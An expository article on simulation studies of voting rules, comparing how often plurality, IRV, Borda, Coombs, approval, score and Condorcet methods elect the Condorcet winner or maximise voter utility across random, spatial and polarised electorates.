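The central candidate wins every two-way contest in the table. But if the rivals are less than about 0.86 standard deviations away, she gets fewer than a third of the first-place votes, so IRV eliminates her at the first count and plurality does not elect her either. Both rules elect her when the rivals are farther out, because most voters in the middle of the electorate then rank her first.

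The Borda count elects the Condorcet winner at every distance. When the rivals are at 0.5, for example, she gets 120 points per 100 voters and each rival gets 90, because almost everyone who doesn't rank her first ranks her second.

When candidates and voters lie on a line and voters rank every candidate sincerely, Coombs's rule cannot eliminate a Condorcet winner. Only the two end candidates receive last places, so a Condorcet winner between them is safe. If the Condorcet winner is at one end, she beats her neighbour, so a majority of voters rank her first. Fewer than half can then rank her last, and the rule eliminates the candidate at the other end. Grofman and Feld remark that the literature on electoral systems has hardly mentioned Coombs's rule.

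IRV and Coombs elect the Condorcet winner almost equally often under impartial culture, but the spatial model separates them because having few first places means different things in the two models. Under impartial culture, candidates with few first places tend to have more last places, since a voter can't rank the same candidate both first and last. With four candidates, the correlation between the two counts is −1/3, so IRV's eliminations are usually sensible.

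When candidates bunch together in a spatial model, two voters on opposite sides of the centre rank them in nearly opposite orders. A candidate whom few voters rank first is therefore also ranked last by few voters. IRV eliminates her because it counts first places, while Coombs keeps her because it counts last places.

### Merrill's nine electorates

Hayes considers Chamberlin and Cohen's correlations arbitrary and doubts that their spatial results generalise. Merrill varied the assumptions one at a time. The spatial elections in Merrill's 1984 article had 201 voters. Dispersion is the standard deviation of the candidates' positions divided by that of the voters' positions. Accurate Democracy reproduces the five-candidate results from Merrill's 1988 book, *Making Multicandidate Elections More Democratic*. It labels them as elections with 1,000 voters, but the figures for uncorrelated issues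 match those Hayes takes from the 1984 article.

| Dispersion | Issues | Correlation | Plurality | Runoff | IRV | Approval | Borda | Coombs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random society | – | – | 60 | 82 | 88 | 67 | 85 | 90 |
| 1.0 | 2 | 0.5 | 57 | 80 | 78 | 74 | 86 | 97 |
| 1.0 | 2 | 0 | 61 | 79 | 83 | 81 | 89 | 95 |
| 1.0 | 4 | 0.5 | 67 | 87 | 86 | 78 | 89 | 97 |
| 1.0 | 4 | 0 | 81 | 96 | 97 | 84 | 92 | 97 |
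| 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 21 | 31 | 34 | 73 | 84 | 90 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 27 | 39 | 38 | 75 | 86 | 90 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.5 | 28 | 44 | 50 | 76 | 87 | 91 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0 | 42 | 62 | 72 | 82 | 88 | 94 |

Across the eight spatial electorates, IRV's Condorcet efficiency ranges from 34% to 97%, plurality's from 21% to 81% and the two-round runoff's from 31% to 96%. Borda stays between 84% and 92%, and Coombs between 90% and 97%. Readers can rerun the random-society results with *Election Simulator 3000*, an open-source program that reproduces the curves in Merrill's 1984 article.

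Halving the candidates' dispersion lowers every rule's score in every comparable pair of rows. IRV loses between 25 and 45 points, whereas Borda loses between 2 and 4. This is the squeeze from the one-dimensional example, where the most central candidate gets fewer first-place votes when the others are closer to the centre.

Adding issues raises the scores of IRV and plurality because it spreads candidates out. If each issue has the same dispersion, a candidate's typical distance from the centre grows with the square root of the number of issues, but the voters' spread in any single direction doesn't change. A rival at distance r takes from a candidate at the centre only the voters more than r/2 out in the rival's direction, whose number falls as r grows. For uncorrelated issues, the typical distances in Merrill's four settings are 0.7, 1, 1.4 and 2 standard deviations of the voters, and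 IRV's scores are 38%, 72%, 83% and 97% respectively.

Correlated issues behave like fewer issues. When every pair among four issues has a correlation of 0.5, 62.5% of the variation lies along one axis. One common measure of the effective number of dimensions is the square of the total variance divided by the sum of the squared variances along the main axes. It equals 1.6 for Merrill's two correlated issues, 2 for two independent ones, 2.3 for four correlated and 4 for four independent. IRV's efficiency rises in the same order at both levels of dispersion, from 78% to 97% at one and from 34% to 72% at the other.

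Plurality, Borda and IRV elect the Condorcet winner less often when there are more candidates. In Merrill's random societies of 25 voters, plurality's rate falls from 79.1% with three candidates to 42.6% with ten, and Borda's falls from 90.8% to 84.3%. *Disagreement of Counting Methods in Simulated Ranked Preference Elections*, by Calia and Sivek, reports the same pattern in a two-dimensional spatial model with 10,000 voters, some of whom left distant candidates off their ballots. Going from four candidates to six lowered plurality's rate from 80% to 63%, IRV's from 94% to 84% and Borda's from 94% to 86%.

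Borda fails to elect the Condorcet winner for a different reason than IRV does. Suppose 51 voters are at −1 and 49 at 1, with candidate A at −1 and candidate B at 1. A wins 51 to 49. Then a third candidate, C, enters at 1.2. The 49 voters on the right rank both B and C above A, while the 51 on the left rank C last, so each of them gives B a point. B wins with 149 Borda points to A's 102, although A is still the first choice of a majority. A side can gain under Borda by running more candidates, and there are more chances for this in a larger field.

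Merrill's scores are hard to compare directly with Chamberlin and Cohen's. With four correlated issues and medium dispersion, IRV scored 60% in their large electorates and 86% in Merrill's. The main axis accounts for a similar share of the variation in both studies, and Merrill's extra candidate should have lowered the score. Electorate size doesn't explain the gap either, since IRV reached only 75% in Chamberlin and Cohen's 21-voter electorates. The two programs probably scaled candidates' positions differently. Both studies show IRV's score falling steeply as candidates move closer together, but a dispersion of 1 may not be equivalent in the two studies.

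### Why spatial electorates usually have a Condorcet winner

Chamberlin and Cohen found a Condorcet winner in 84–85% of their impartial-culture elections and 92–100% of their spatial ones. In Merrill's five-candidate table, a Condorcet winner exists in 76% of elections in the random society and at least 98% in every spatial electorate.

A random sample of voters from a symmetric distribution is only slightly lopsided, so majorities nearly always prefer the candidate nearer the centre. A cycle would require several pairs of candidates to be almost equally far from the centre, whereas under impartial culture every two-way contest is a near-tie.

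Laslier measured how often a Condorcet winner exists in four kinds of culture. Besides impartial culture and spatial cultures, he used "Rousseauist" cultures, in which voters agree on the goal but make mistakes about which option is best, and distributive cultures, in which each option divides a cake among the voters and everyone wants the largest slice. These are his results for 11 voters:

| Culture | 3 options | 5 options | 15 options |
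|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial, one dimension | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Spatial, two dimensions | 98.9% | 96.6% | 83.3% |
| Rousseauist | – | 87.7% | 86.5% |
| Impartial | 92.0% | 74.6% | 44.5% |
| Distributive, unequal slices | 82.5% | 50.0% | 2.9% |
| Distributive, nearly equal slices | 75.2% | 35.1% | 0.2% |

Cake-division produces more cycles than impartial culture. The theorem that impartial culture is the worst case doesn't apply to cake-division, because the voters' preferences are not independent. The slices must add up to one cake, so no option can give everybody a large slice, and a majority can often gain by taking from the other voters.

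Adding voters makes a Condorcet winner more likely to exist in spatial simulations and less likely under impartial culture. With 50 candidates scattered over a four-dimensional box, Laslier found a Condorcet winner in 46% of elections with 5 voters and 91% with 99. Under impartial culture with 50 candidates, the share fell from 41% with 3 voters to 20% with 11. He warns that the spatial result is partly due to his use of uniform boxes, since a large sample from one is almost symmetric.

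Condorcet efficiency covers only elections that have a Condorcet winner. With five candidates, this excludes about a quarter of random-society elections, the ones with cycles, but only 1% or 2% of spatial ones.

### Polarised electorates

Polarisation can leave a central candidate with few first places even when her rivals are far away. With two equal camps of voters, normally distributed around −1 and 1 with standard deviation 0.25, and candidates at −1, 0 and 1, only 2.3% of voters rank the middle candidate first. She still beats either rival by 51.1% to 48.9%, because the whole of the opposite camp and a few voters in the rival's own camp prefer her. If the standard deviation is 0.70 and the camps overlap, she gets 22% of first places and wins each two-way contest with 61%. IRV eliminates her in both cases.

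A Condorcet winner with 2.3% of first places is a weak example of a candidate IRV should have elected. She wins head-to-head by only about two points, and under a narrow Gaussian she has much less total utility than either rival. Condorcet efficiency still counts her elimination as a complete failure, just like eliminating a candidate who would win 61 to 39.

*Electoral Systems Simulator* (Mukherjee, 2026) simulated five candidates and a polarised electorate of 5,000 voters in two dimensions, with 55% of voters in one camp and 45% in the other. Plurality, the two-round runoff and IRV all elected a candidate from the larger camp. The simulated positions imply that the centrist candidate would have beaten that candidate head-to-head by only about 51% to 49%. In electorates with a single peak or a dominant party, Borda, score voting and a Condorcet method all elected the same candidate.

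A study by Atkinson, Foley and Ganz, which *Candidate Moderation under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting* summarises and extends, used a survey to model polarisation. It placed voters in each American state on a line according to how strongly they identified with a party, which in most states produced two peaks near the ends. It then simulated 100,000 elections per state, each with four randomly chosen voters as the candidates. In most states, IRV winners were on average much farther from the median voter than Condorcet winners. The candidates are as widely spread as the voters, so moderates are squeezed out because few voters are in the middle, not because the candidates bunch together.

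As the later paper points out, the placement of voters is questionable because a strong Democrat may not be on the far left and someone who identifies with neither party may not be a centrist. That paper's model uses voters' answers about ideology, which in many states form three clusters, including one in the middle. The gap between the rules is much smaller when many simulated voters leave candidates unranked.

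Accurate Democracy cites Merrill's book for the finding that IRV's Condorcet efficiency falls in a polarised society and rises when voters are uncertain about candidates' positions. Uncertainty could have this effect by adding noise to the rankings, which would move the electorate towards impartial culture, where IRV scores well.

### Where IRV must elect a moderate

Tomlinson, Ugander and Kleinberg proved in *The Moderating Effect of Instant Runoff Voting* (2023) that on a line there is a limit to how extreme an IRV winner can be if a moderate is running. Their later paper, *Exclusion Zones of Instant Runoff Voting* (2025), extends this idea. A set of positions is an exclusion zone if the winner must come from inside it whenever at least one candidate is there. For voters spread evenly from 0 to 1, the interval from 1/6 to 5/6 is an exclusion zone for IRV, and no smaller interval is.

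Suppose only one candidate remains inside the interval. Her nearest rival on the left is below 1/6 and her nearest rival on the right is above 5/6. She gets every voter from the midpoint between her and the left rival to the midpoint between her and the right rival. That stretch is longer than half the distance between 1/6 and 5/6, so it contains more than a third of the electorate. If she has no rival on one side, she gets even more votes. When three or more candidates remain, the one with the fewest votes has at most a third, so IRV cannot eliminate her. When two remain, she is closer to the median voter than her opponent and wins.

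No smaller interval works. If one candidate is at 1/2 and two others are just inside 1/6 and 5/6, the two outer candidates each get slightly more than a third of first-choice votes, and the central candidate gets slightly less and is eliminated under IRV.

The same reasoning gives a zone for a normally distributed electorate, again covering the middle two-thirds of voters, those within 0.97 standard deviations of the centre. Such a zone offers little protection in a divided electorate. With the two narrow camps from the earlier example, IRV eliminates a candidate at 0 unless her rivals are at least 1.79 from the centre, farther out than 99.9% of voters.

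On a line, a Condorcet method's smallest exclusion zone is the median point alone, whereas plurality with evenly spread voters guarantees only that a candidate at the exact end of the line will not win if another candidate is between the two ends.

The guarantee does not extend to two or more dimensions. Tomlinson and colleagues prove that when voters are spread evenly over a rectangle, or a box in any higher number of dimensions, IRV has no exclusion zone apart from the whole space. For any smaller region of moderate positions, IRV can elect someone outside the region even when a candidate inside it runs. Their proof builds a chain of elections in which a candidate at the centre loses the first, the winner of each election loses the next, and the last winner stands at a position that loses every two-way contest. Any exclusion zone must include the centre and every position that can beat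 one of its members. It must therefore include every winner in the chain, and since every other position beats the last winner's, it must include the whole space.

In Merrill's figures, IRV's average performance improves as issues are added, even though its guarantee vanishes. Both results can hold because the theorem concerns the worst possible set of candidates, while the simulations draw candidates at random, which rarely produces that set. Irregular spaces can still have zones. Tomlinson and colleagues found probable zones in 33 of 56 real school friendship networks, where voters prefer candidates closer to them in the network, but these zones covered 95% of the network on average and so excluded only the fringe.

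### When the Condorcet winner is the wrong target

Laslier's Rousseauist and distributive cultures each have their own standard of a good winner, so they can be used to test whether the Condorcet winner is a good choice. In the Rousseauist culture, the options have a true order from best to worst. With the settings Laslier used to compare rules, a voter ranks two neighbouring options correctly about 60% of the time, and the best and fifth-best about 87% of the time. With five voters and five options, a Condorcet winner existed in 74.5% of elections and was the best option in 51.8% of all elections. In more than a fifth of elections, a Condorcet method would therefore have counted as successful by this measure while electing an option that was not the best.

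Copeland's rule, a Condorcet method, chose options with an average true rank of 2.05, where 1 is best, compared with 1.27 for the Borda count. The Condorcet winner depends on whether the best option beats its close competitor, while Borda also uses comparisons between distant options, which voters usually get right. With 15 options and 11 voters, the averages were 2.35 for Copeland and 1.10 for Borda.

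Laslier used the Gini index, on which 0 means equal slices, to measure how unequal the winning division was in the distributive culture with unequal slices. With 15 options and 11 voters, the index was 0.26 for Copeland and Borda, 0.42 for a random choice, and 0.54 for plurality. A proposal wins first places by giving large slices to a few voters and little to the rest, so plurality chooses more unequal divisions than a random choice does. Plurality elects the farthest candidate in Chamberlin and Cohen's spatial elections for much the same reason.

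### Which orderings survive

Plurality has the lowest Condorcet efficiency in all nine of Merrill's electorates and all eight of Chamberlin and Cohen's. In Laslier's one-dimensional elections with 11 voters, plurality elected the Condorcet winner 73.6% of the time with three candidates and 30.5% with 15, while Borda did so 86.8% and 61.6% of the time. Plurality does poorly whichever benchmark is used, but the size of its deficit varies.

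Borda beats approval voting in every row of Merrill's table, by 6 to 18 points, and Coombs matches or beats every other non-Condorcet rule in each row. The same is true of Coombs in Chamberlin and Cohen's large electorates, except that IRV beats it by one point under impartial culture and Borda beats it by four at low dispersion. All these results assume that voters rank every candidate sincerely, and Coombs depends on that assumption more than most rules because it counts last-place votes.

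IRV elects the Condorcet winner more often than Borda in Merrill's random society (88% to 85%) and in Chamberlin and Cohen's impartial culture. It does so less often in seven of Merrill's eight spatial electorates, by as much as 50 points. In the eighth, which has four independent issues and widely spread candidates, IRV leads by 97% to 92%. Which rule does better therefore depends on how much space the other candidates leave around the central one, not only on whether the model is impartial culture or spatial.

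IRV and approval voting also change places. IRV leads by 21 points in the random society and by smaller margins when dispersion is 1.0, but approval leads in all four rows where dispersion is 0.5. In one of them, approval scores 73% and IRV 34%. A researcher who relied on impartial culture alone would rank IRV well above approval and slightly above Borda, with no sign that either ordering could change under a different model.

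The effect of candidate dispersion also depends on how voters judge candidates. If voters give equal weight to distance and direction, as Merrill and Grofman's theory allows, and the neutral point is the centre of the electorate, candidates with a dispersion of 1.0 get the same ballots that candidates at 0.5 would get from voters who care only about distance. With two independent issues, this would lower IRV's Condorcet efficiency from 83% to 38% with the candidates' positions unchanged.

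## Simulations scored by the voters' total utility

Coombs beat approval voting on Condorcet efficiency by 12 to 23 points in all of Merrill's five-candidate electorates, but approval moved ahead of Coombs when Merrill scored the rules by total utility. The utility ranking, from worst to best, was roughly plurality, the two-round runoff, IRV, Coombs, approval, Black's procedure and the Borda count. A rule can often pass over the Condorcet winner and lose little utility if the candidate it elects is nearly as well liked.

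A year earlier, Bordley's *A pragmatic method for evaluating election schemes through simulation* (1983) compared six election systems, using ideas from ethics and political theory to decide what counts as a good result. Bordley judged approval voting a good choice for mass elections.

Accurate Democracy's *Different uses for voting* reproduces a row from Merrill's 1988 book that measures how far the two standards diverge, using the Condorcet efficiency of an imaginary rule that always elects the candidate with the highest total utility. With five candidates, that rule's efficiency is 78% in the random society and between 80% and 90% in the eight spatial electorates. In the random society, IRV scored 88% and Coombs 90%, both higher than the imaginary rule.

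The Condorcet winner is nearly always also the utilitarian winner in a large electorate with a round distribution of voters, so the disagreement in the spatial electorates is larger than one might expect. Small samples and correlated issues explain some of it. Merrill probably also contributed to it by changing the utilities before adding them up.

### Rescaling each voter's utilities

Merrill rescaled each voter's utilities to a common range, whereas Weber added them as drawn. The usual method sets a voter's favourite to 1 and her least favourite to 0, and places the others proportionally in between. A voter with utilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 and a voter with 0.70, 0.75 and 0.80 both end up with 0, 0.5 and 1, although the first cares six times as much about the result.

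With two candidates, rescaling gives every voter utilities of 1 and 0, so majority voting always elects the utilitarian winner and scores 100%. In Weber's model, majority voting scores 81.6%.

With three candidates in a random society, a rescaled voter's utilities are 1, M and 0, where M is uniform between 0 and 1. Only differences between candidates matter, so we can subtract the voter's own average, (1 + M)/3, from each. The squares of the three results add up to 5/9 on average. Plurality points of 1, 0 and 0, treated the same way, have squares that add up to 2/3. The points and utilities, multiplied together and summed over the candidates, average 1/2. In a large electorate, the rule's efficiency is the correlation between the two:

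Plurality, three candidates, rescaled: (1/2) ÷ √(2/3 × 5/9) = 82.2%

The same calculation works for other rules that add up points. Each cell in the next table gives the efficiency in percent, first with the original utilities and then with rescaled ones. Under approval voting, each voter approves the candidates in the upper half of her own utility range. Under score voting, she scores each candidate with her rescaled utility.

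| Candidates | Plurality | Approval | Borda count | Score voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81.6 / 100 | 81.6 / 100 | 81.6 / 100 | 81.6 / 100 |
| 3 | 75.0 / 82.2 | 87.5 / 95.9 | 86.6 / 94.9 | 91.3 / 100 |
| 5 | 64.5 / 66.8 | 88.1 / 91.2 | 91.3 / 94.5 | 96.6 / 100 |
| 10 | 49.8 / 50.3 | 87.2 / 88.0 | 95.3 / 96.2 | 99.1 / 100 |

Rescaling raises every score but never changes the order of the rules, because it divides all four scores in a row by the same number (0.913 for three candidates). When utilities are independent and uniform, the width of a voter's range is unrelated to how the candidates are ordered and spaced within it. A voter with a wide range is therefore no more likely than anyone else to prefer a particular candidate, and giving her the same weight as other voters lowers every rule's score by the same proportion.

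This also applies to rules that don't add up points. With three candidates, Black's procedure scores 84.5% with the original utilities and 92.5% with rescaled ones, about two percentage points behind Borda in both cases.

In a spatial model, the difference in utility between a voter's best and worst candidates depends on her position. Rescaling this range to 1 for every voter can therefore change which candidate is best. In the electorate of 41 voters at 0, 20 at 3 and 39 at 10, quadratic utility gives each voter at 0 a range of 25, each voter at 3 a range of 9 and each voter at 10 a range of 75. Rescaling takes weight away from the voters at 10 and gives it to those at 3. Under a Gaussian of width 1, rescaling instead gives more weight to the voters at 10, because it magnifies their minute preferences, as score ballots do.

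| Utility form | Best, original | Best, rescaled | IRV's score, original | IRV's score, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | B | B | −35% | −29% |
| Quadratic | C | B | 100% | −25% |
| Gaussian, width 1 | A | C | −95% | 100% |

The ballots, IRV's winner and the utility functions are the same in both columns of each pair.

Rescaling is defensible because votes give no way to compare one person's unit of utility with another's, and equal ranges at least give every voter the same weight in the total. But a voter who barely prefers one candidate to another then counts as much as one whose livelihood depends on the result.

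Rescaling also makes the best candidate depend on who else is running. Suppose 60 voters prefer X to Y and 40 prefer Y to X. With only two candidates, X has a total of 60 and Y has 40. Then a third candidate, Z, enters, and the 60 strongly dislike Z. Their utilities for X, Y and Z become 1, 0.9 and 0, while the other 40 have 0, 1 and 0.5. X still has 60, but Y now has 94, even though no voter's opinion of X or Y has changed.

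### Averaging over elections

The largest simulation study scored by utility is *The Social Utility of Voting Revisited* (2024), by Wesley Holliday and Eric Pacuit. They compared 36 voting methods in a spatial model with 15 parameters. The simulations took nearly a million hours of processor time. Condorcet methods and the Borda count had the highest expected social utility, and IRV and plurality did significantly worse.

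In *Axiomatizations of a simple Condorcet voting method*, Holliday (2025) cites this work to support a rule for American general elections with four finalists. The rule elects the candidate with the most head-to-head wins and, if several tie, whichever of them has the smallest head-to-head loss. *On the performance of voting systems in spatial voting simulations* reached a similar result with up to 15 candidates. It scored rules by whether they chose the candidate with the lowest total disutility, and Condorcet methods did best under every distribution of voters and candidates it tested.

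Holliday and Pacuit also changed the measure. Social utility efficiency averages the utilities over all the elections and then takes a ratio, whereas their expected social utility performance scores each election separately and then averages the scores. Their measure therefore gives an election between almost equally good candidates as much weight as one in which the choice matters a great deal.

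The difference can be very large for a rule that suffers from the centre squeeze. Suppose the normally distributed voters of the previous section again choose between a central candidate and two rivals equally far on either side of her. In half the elections, the rivals are 0.5 from the centre and IRV eliminates her. In the other half, they are 2 from the centre and IRV elects her.

When IRV elects one of the rivals, it scores −50%, because the two rivals are equally good and pull the average candidate towards themselves. This is true under all three utility forms and at any distance. IRV's record over the whole set of elections is then:

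| Measure | IRV's score |
|---|---|
| Condorcet efficiency | 50% |
| Average of the scores for each election | 25% |
| Social utility efficiency, linear | 89% |
| Social utility efficiency, quadratic | 91% |
| Social utility efficiency, Gaussian, width 1 | 87% |

The utility form changes the score by only four points here, but scoring each election separately lowers it by more than 60. Electing a rival at 0.5 adds about 0.10 to the average voter's distance from the winner, while electing one at 2 would add 1.22. Social utility efficiency gives close elections little weight because electing the worse candidate in them reduces total utility only slightly.

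Averaging the utilities before dividing is better for estimating how much welfare a country would lose over many elections. Averaging the separate scores makes sense if the size of the stakes in a simulated election is an artifact of how the program draws candidates. It also keeps a few elections with very distant candidates from dominating the result, but one election can still lower the average a lot, because the lowest possible score with m candidates is −(m − 1) × 100%.

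Social utility efficiency and the average of per-election scores can rank two rules in opposite orders. Suppose the best candidate is 100 units above the average candidate in one election and 1 unit above in another. Rule P elects the best candidate in the first election and one who is 1 unit below average in the second. Rule Q elects a candidate 60 units above average in the first and the best candidate in the second. P has a social utility efficiency of 98% and Q has 60%, but if each election is scored separately, P averages 0% and Q averages 80%.

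### Elections in which majority rule loses utility

Condorcet methods lead in most of these simulations partly because the electorates are roughly symmetric, so the Condorcet winner and the utilitarian winner are usually the same candidate. The lead can disappear if voters form separate camps.

Take the two narrow camps of voters from the previous section, centred on −1 and 1, with candidates at −1, 0 and 1. Condorcet methods and the Borda count elect the middle candidate, while plurality and IRV elect one from a camp. Under linear utility, Condorcet methods score 100% and IRV scores −50%, even though the average voter is only slightly closer to the middle candidate (1.00 away) than to either of the others (1.10 away). Quadratic utility and a Gaussian utility of width 1 give the same scores. With a Gaussian of width 0.5, the candidates in the camps have the highest total utility, so IRV scores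 100% and Condorcet methods score −200%.

Majority rule can also score badly when utility is not Gaussian. McCune and Wilson, who measured social utility as minus the sum of distances, note that even a Condorcet winner can have the lowest social utility of all the candidates. This happens in the earlier example of 51 voters at 0 and 49 at 10, with candidates at −2 and 3, if a third candidate is added at 8.

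| Candidate | First places | Borda points | Total distance from voters | Score-voting total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At −2 | 51 | 102 | 690 | 51 |
| At 3 | 0 | 100 | 496 | 67 |
| At 8 | 49 | 98 | 506 | 49 |

A majority of voters rank the candidate at −2 first, so plurality, IRV and every Condorcet method elect her. The Borda count elects her too. She has the lowest total linear utility. Score voting elects the candidate at 3, who has the highest.

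McCune and Wilson found that IRV elected the candidate with the lowest utility in more than 20% of elections in some polarised models, though such high rates were rare and most of their percentages were between 0% and 5%. An election like the one above would count towards these percentages, even though a Condorcet method would elect the same candidate. To find out how much of the loss is due to IRV itself, a researcher has to score a Condorcet method on the same elections.

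### Welfare measures other than the sum

Adding up utilities is one of many ways to combine them. In the electorate with groups of 41, 20 and 39 voters, B has the highest total under linear utility. If candidates are judged only by how their worst-off voter fares, C is best, because nobody is more than 5 away from C, while some voters are 7 away from B and 10 away from A.

A contributor to *Thoughts on voting methods*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, objects that a good rule should aim for something like a bargaining solution instead of the utilitarian sum. Heitzig and Simmons studied a rule of this kind, the Nash Lottery. Voters rate the options, and the rule assigns each option a probability of winning. It chooses the probabilities that maximize this quantity, where a voter's expected rating is the average of her ratings weighted by those probabilities:

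Sum over voters of log(expected rating)

The logarithm falls steeply as an expected rating approaches zero, so the rule avoids giving any group a very low expected rating. If the 100 voters submit their rescaled linear utilities as ratings, the Nash Lottery elects B with probability 59/60 and A with probability 1/60. A has a small chance of winning because the 41 voters at 0 rate B at only 0.4.

Heitzig and Simmons compared this and another new lottery method with eight existing rules in more than 2.5 million simulated group decisions. They used five models of preferences, including the linear, quadratic and Gaussian spatial models. Voters were sincere, lazy or strategic, and could change their ballots after seeing polls.

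A voter's satisfaction was 1 if her favourite option won and 0 if her least favourite did. Average satisfaction was about 67% for plurality, approval, score voting and IRV, and 61% for the Simpson–Kramer method, a Condorcet rule that breaks cycles by choosing the candidate whose worst defeat is smallest. Three older lottery methods averaged 57%.

This is the reverse of Holliday and Pacuit's ordering, in which Condorcet methods beat plurality and IRV comfortably. The studies differ in so many ways that it is hard to say why. Heitzig and Simmons modelled everyday group decisions, mixed several kinds of behaviour and did not subtract the satisfaction that a random option would give.

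In these simulations, the distribution of preferences had a larger effect on most results than the voters' behaviour or how often voters could revise their ballots. On average, the deterministic rules produced somewhat more welfare than the lotteries, but the lotteries matched or beat them under some preference models and welfare measures. One of the measures was Gini–Sen welfare, which is average utility reduced according to how unequally it is distributed.

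Heitzig and Simmons argue that inequality under majority rule is a bigger problem than the welfare lost by using their lotteries. In more than 75% of cases, the utility gap between the average voter and the worst-off voter under score voting was at least seven times the average utility lost by switching to their second method, MaxParC.

### Survey ratings in place of distances

A researcher can avoid choosing a utility form by asking people how much they like each candidate. American election surveys include a "feeling thermometer", on which respondents rate politicians from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Merrill and Tideman (1991), in *The relative efficiency of approval and Condorcet voting procedures*, used the scores from the presidential election surveys of 1972 to 1984 as utilities. They assumed that voters would rank candidates by score, and tried several assumptions about whom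 voters would approve.

Approval voting and a Condorcet method elected candidates with very similar average utility, while plurality, with sincere voters, did significantly worse. The similarity is useful evidence because the thermometer scores did not come from a spatial model or from independent random draws. In Merrill's spatial electorates, approval trailed every Condorcet method by at least 16 points on Condorcet efficiency, so approval looks much weaker by that measure than by average utility.

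Thermometer scores are hard to compare between respondents. One respondent may give every politician between 40 and 60 while another uses the whole range, and nobody knows whether the second feels more strongly or just answers differently. Adding the raw scores assumes that the second feels more strongly, while rescaling them first assumes that the two only answer differently.

Hansen built seven-candidate elections from Yahoo! users' ratings of musical artists, with about a hundred times as many voters as earlier analyses. He compared plurality, the Borda count, score voting and a version of approval voting in which everyone approves two candidates. The results agreed strongly with Merrill's simulations, and very few elections lacked a Condorcet winner. Rating musicians is very different from choosing a government, and the ratings also have a structure that impartial culture leaves out,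 because people who like one artist tend to like similar ones.

### Turning utilities into approvals and scores

The rule a program uses to fill in approval ballots can change approval voting's score a great deal. In a large random society with m candidates and original utilities, suppose every voter approves her k favourites. Then:

Social utility efficiency = √(3m × k(m − k)/(m − 1)) ÷ (m + 1)

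With ten candidates, approval voting scores 50% if each voter approves one candidate, the same as plurality. It scores 66% if each voter approves two, 76% for three and 83% for five. If each voter instead approves every candidate in the upper half of her own range, it scores 87%, within nine points of Borda. The electorate and the rule are the same in all these cases. A comparison in which approval beats IRV by a few points is therefore weak evidence unless it is repeated with other assumptions about how many candidates people approve.

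Simulations of score voting must also assume how voters turn their utilities into scores. The program may use the original utilities as scores, or rescale each ballot so that the favourite gets the top score and the least favourite gets zero, and real voters could do either.

Warren Smith, a mathematician who campaigns for score voting under the name "range voting", uses a measure he calls Bayesian regret. It is the mean utility of the best candidate minus the mean utility of the elected one, so lower is better. It contains the same information as social utility efficiency:

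Social utility efficiency = 1 − (regret of the rule ÷ regret of a random candidate)

In Weber's random society of 25 voters and three candidates, a randomly chosen candidate has a regret of 1.22 and plurality has a regret of 0.29, so plurality again removes 76% of the regret of a random choice. *Range voting produces the highest voter satisfaction index*, on Smith's website, reports that score voting improves on plurality by about as much as plurality improves on choosing a random winner. The figures come from 2 of 720 models, each with millions of simulated elections, and do not show how the ordering of the rules varies across the other models.

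The statistician Jameson Quinn calls the same ratio voter satisfaction efficiency. The Center for Election Science explains the name partly by distinguishing a voter's satisfaction with the result from the benefit she eventually gets from the winner's time in office. A voter can be expected to judge only her satisfaction on election day.

Quinn's simulations group voters into clusters within larger clusters, so that people who agree on some issues are likely to agree on others. Depending on the scenario, the best rule was score voting, ranked pairs or STAR voting, which Wolk, Quinn and Ogren present as a modern alternative in *STAR Voting, equality of voice, and voter satisfaction*. Ranked pairs is a Condorcet method that accepts two-way results in order of their margins and ignores any that would complete a cycle.

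STAR stands for "score then automatic runoff". Voters score the candidates, and the two with the highest totals become finalists. The winner is the finalist whom more voters scored above the other. In the example of 51 voters at 0 and 49 at 10, the finalists are the candidates at 3 and −2, with score totals of 67 and 51. The candidate at −2 wins the runoff by 51 to 49, even though she has the lowest total utility. The runoff can therefore cancel the gain from collecting scores when a narrow majority prefers the finalist with lower total utility.

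Critics object that these simulations favour rating ballots by design. The program generates a number for how much each voter likes each candidate, copies the numbers onto the score ballots, and then evaluates the winner by adding up the same numbers. Score voting gets 100% in the rescaled half of the earlier table because the rule and the measure are the same calculation.

Supporters reply that a ballot recording how much people care ought to do well if the aim is to choose the candidate who benefits them most. They also point out that score voting can do well even when the ballots don't match the measure exactly. With three candidates, it falls from 100% to 91.3% if voters stretch their ballots and the researcher adds up the original utilities, but it still beats the other rules in the table. Another version of the reply adds "ignorance", a random error between a candidate's true value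 to a voter and the value she bases her vote on.

Adding random voter errors to a simulation of a random society does not resolve the objection. Suppose utilities and errors are independent and normally distributed, each with the same spread across voters and candidates. The best estimate of a candidate's true value, relative to the average, is then a fixed fraction of her perceived value. Each rule's true gain over a random candidate is the same fraction of its perceived gain, so errors lower every rule's score by the same proportion. If the errors vary as much as the utilities, every rule keeps 71% of its error-free score, and score voting stays first by the same ratio.

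The objection is stronger when there are few candidates. In the rescaled random society, Borda trails score voting by five points with three candidates and by less than four with ten, because a long ranking contains most of the information that ratings would add. In a large, round spatial electorate, a Condorcet method is close to 100%, which leaves score voting almost nothing to gain. Rating ballots therefore have an advantage mostly in elections where the majority and the total utility favour different candidates, and there the advantage also depends on whether voters' scores mean what the program assumes.

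## Simulations with strategic voters, incomplete ballots and candidates who choose positions

Nearly all the scores so far come from simulations in which voters vote sincerely and rank every candidate, and candidates' positions are drawn at random. Researchers have replaced each of these assumptions, and doing so often changes the order of the rules by score.

### How a group of voters gains by misreporting

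Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that, with three or more candidates, every voting rule that involves neither a dictator nor chance sometimes rewards an insincere ballot, but their theorem does not establish how often this happens.

Suppose 48 voters rank B>A>C, 46 rank A>B>C and 6 rank C>A>B. Plurality elects B, but the 6 supporters of C can elect A by 52 to 48 if they vote for A instead, a strategy called compromising. The Borda count elects A with 146 points to B's 142. If the 48 supporters of B falsely rank A last, a strategy called burying, A drops to 98 points and B wins.

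IRV eliminates C and elects A, and B's supporters can't prevent it. A beats B in any final count, so B's supporters would have to get A eliminated first. To lift C above A's 46 first places, they would have to give C at least 41 of their ballots, which would leave B with 7 and eliminate B instead of A.

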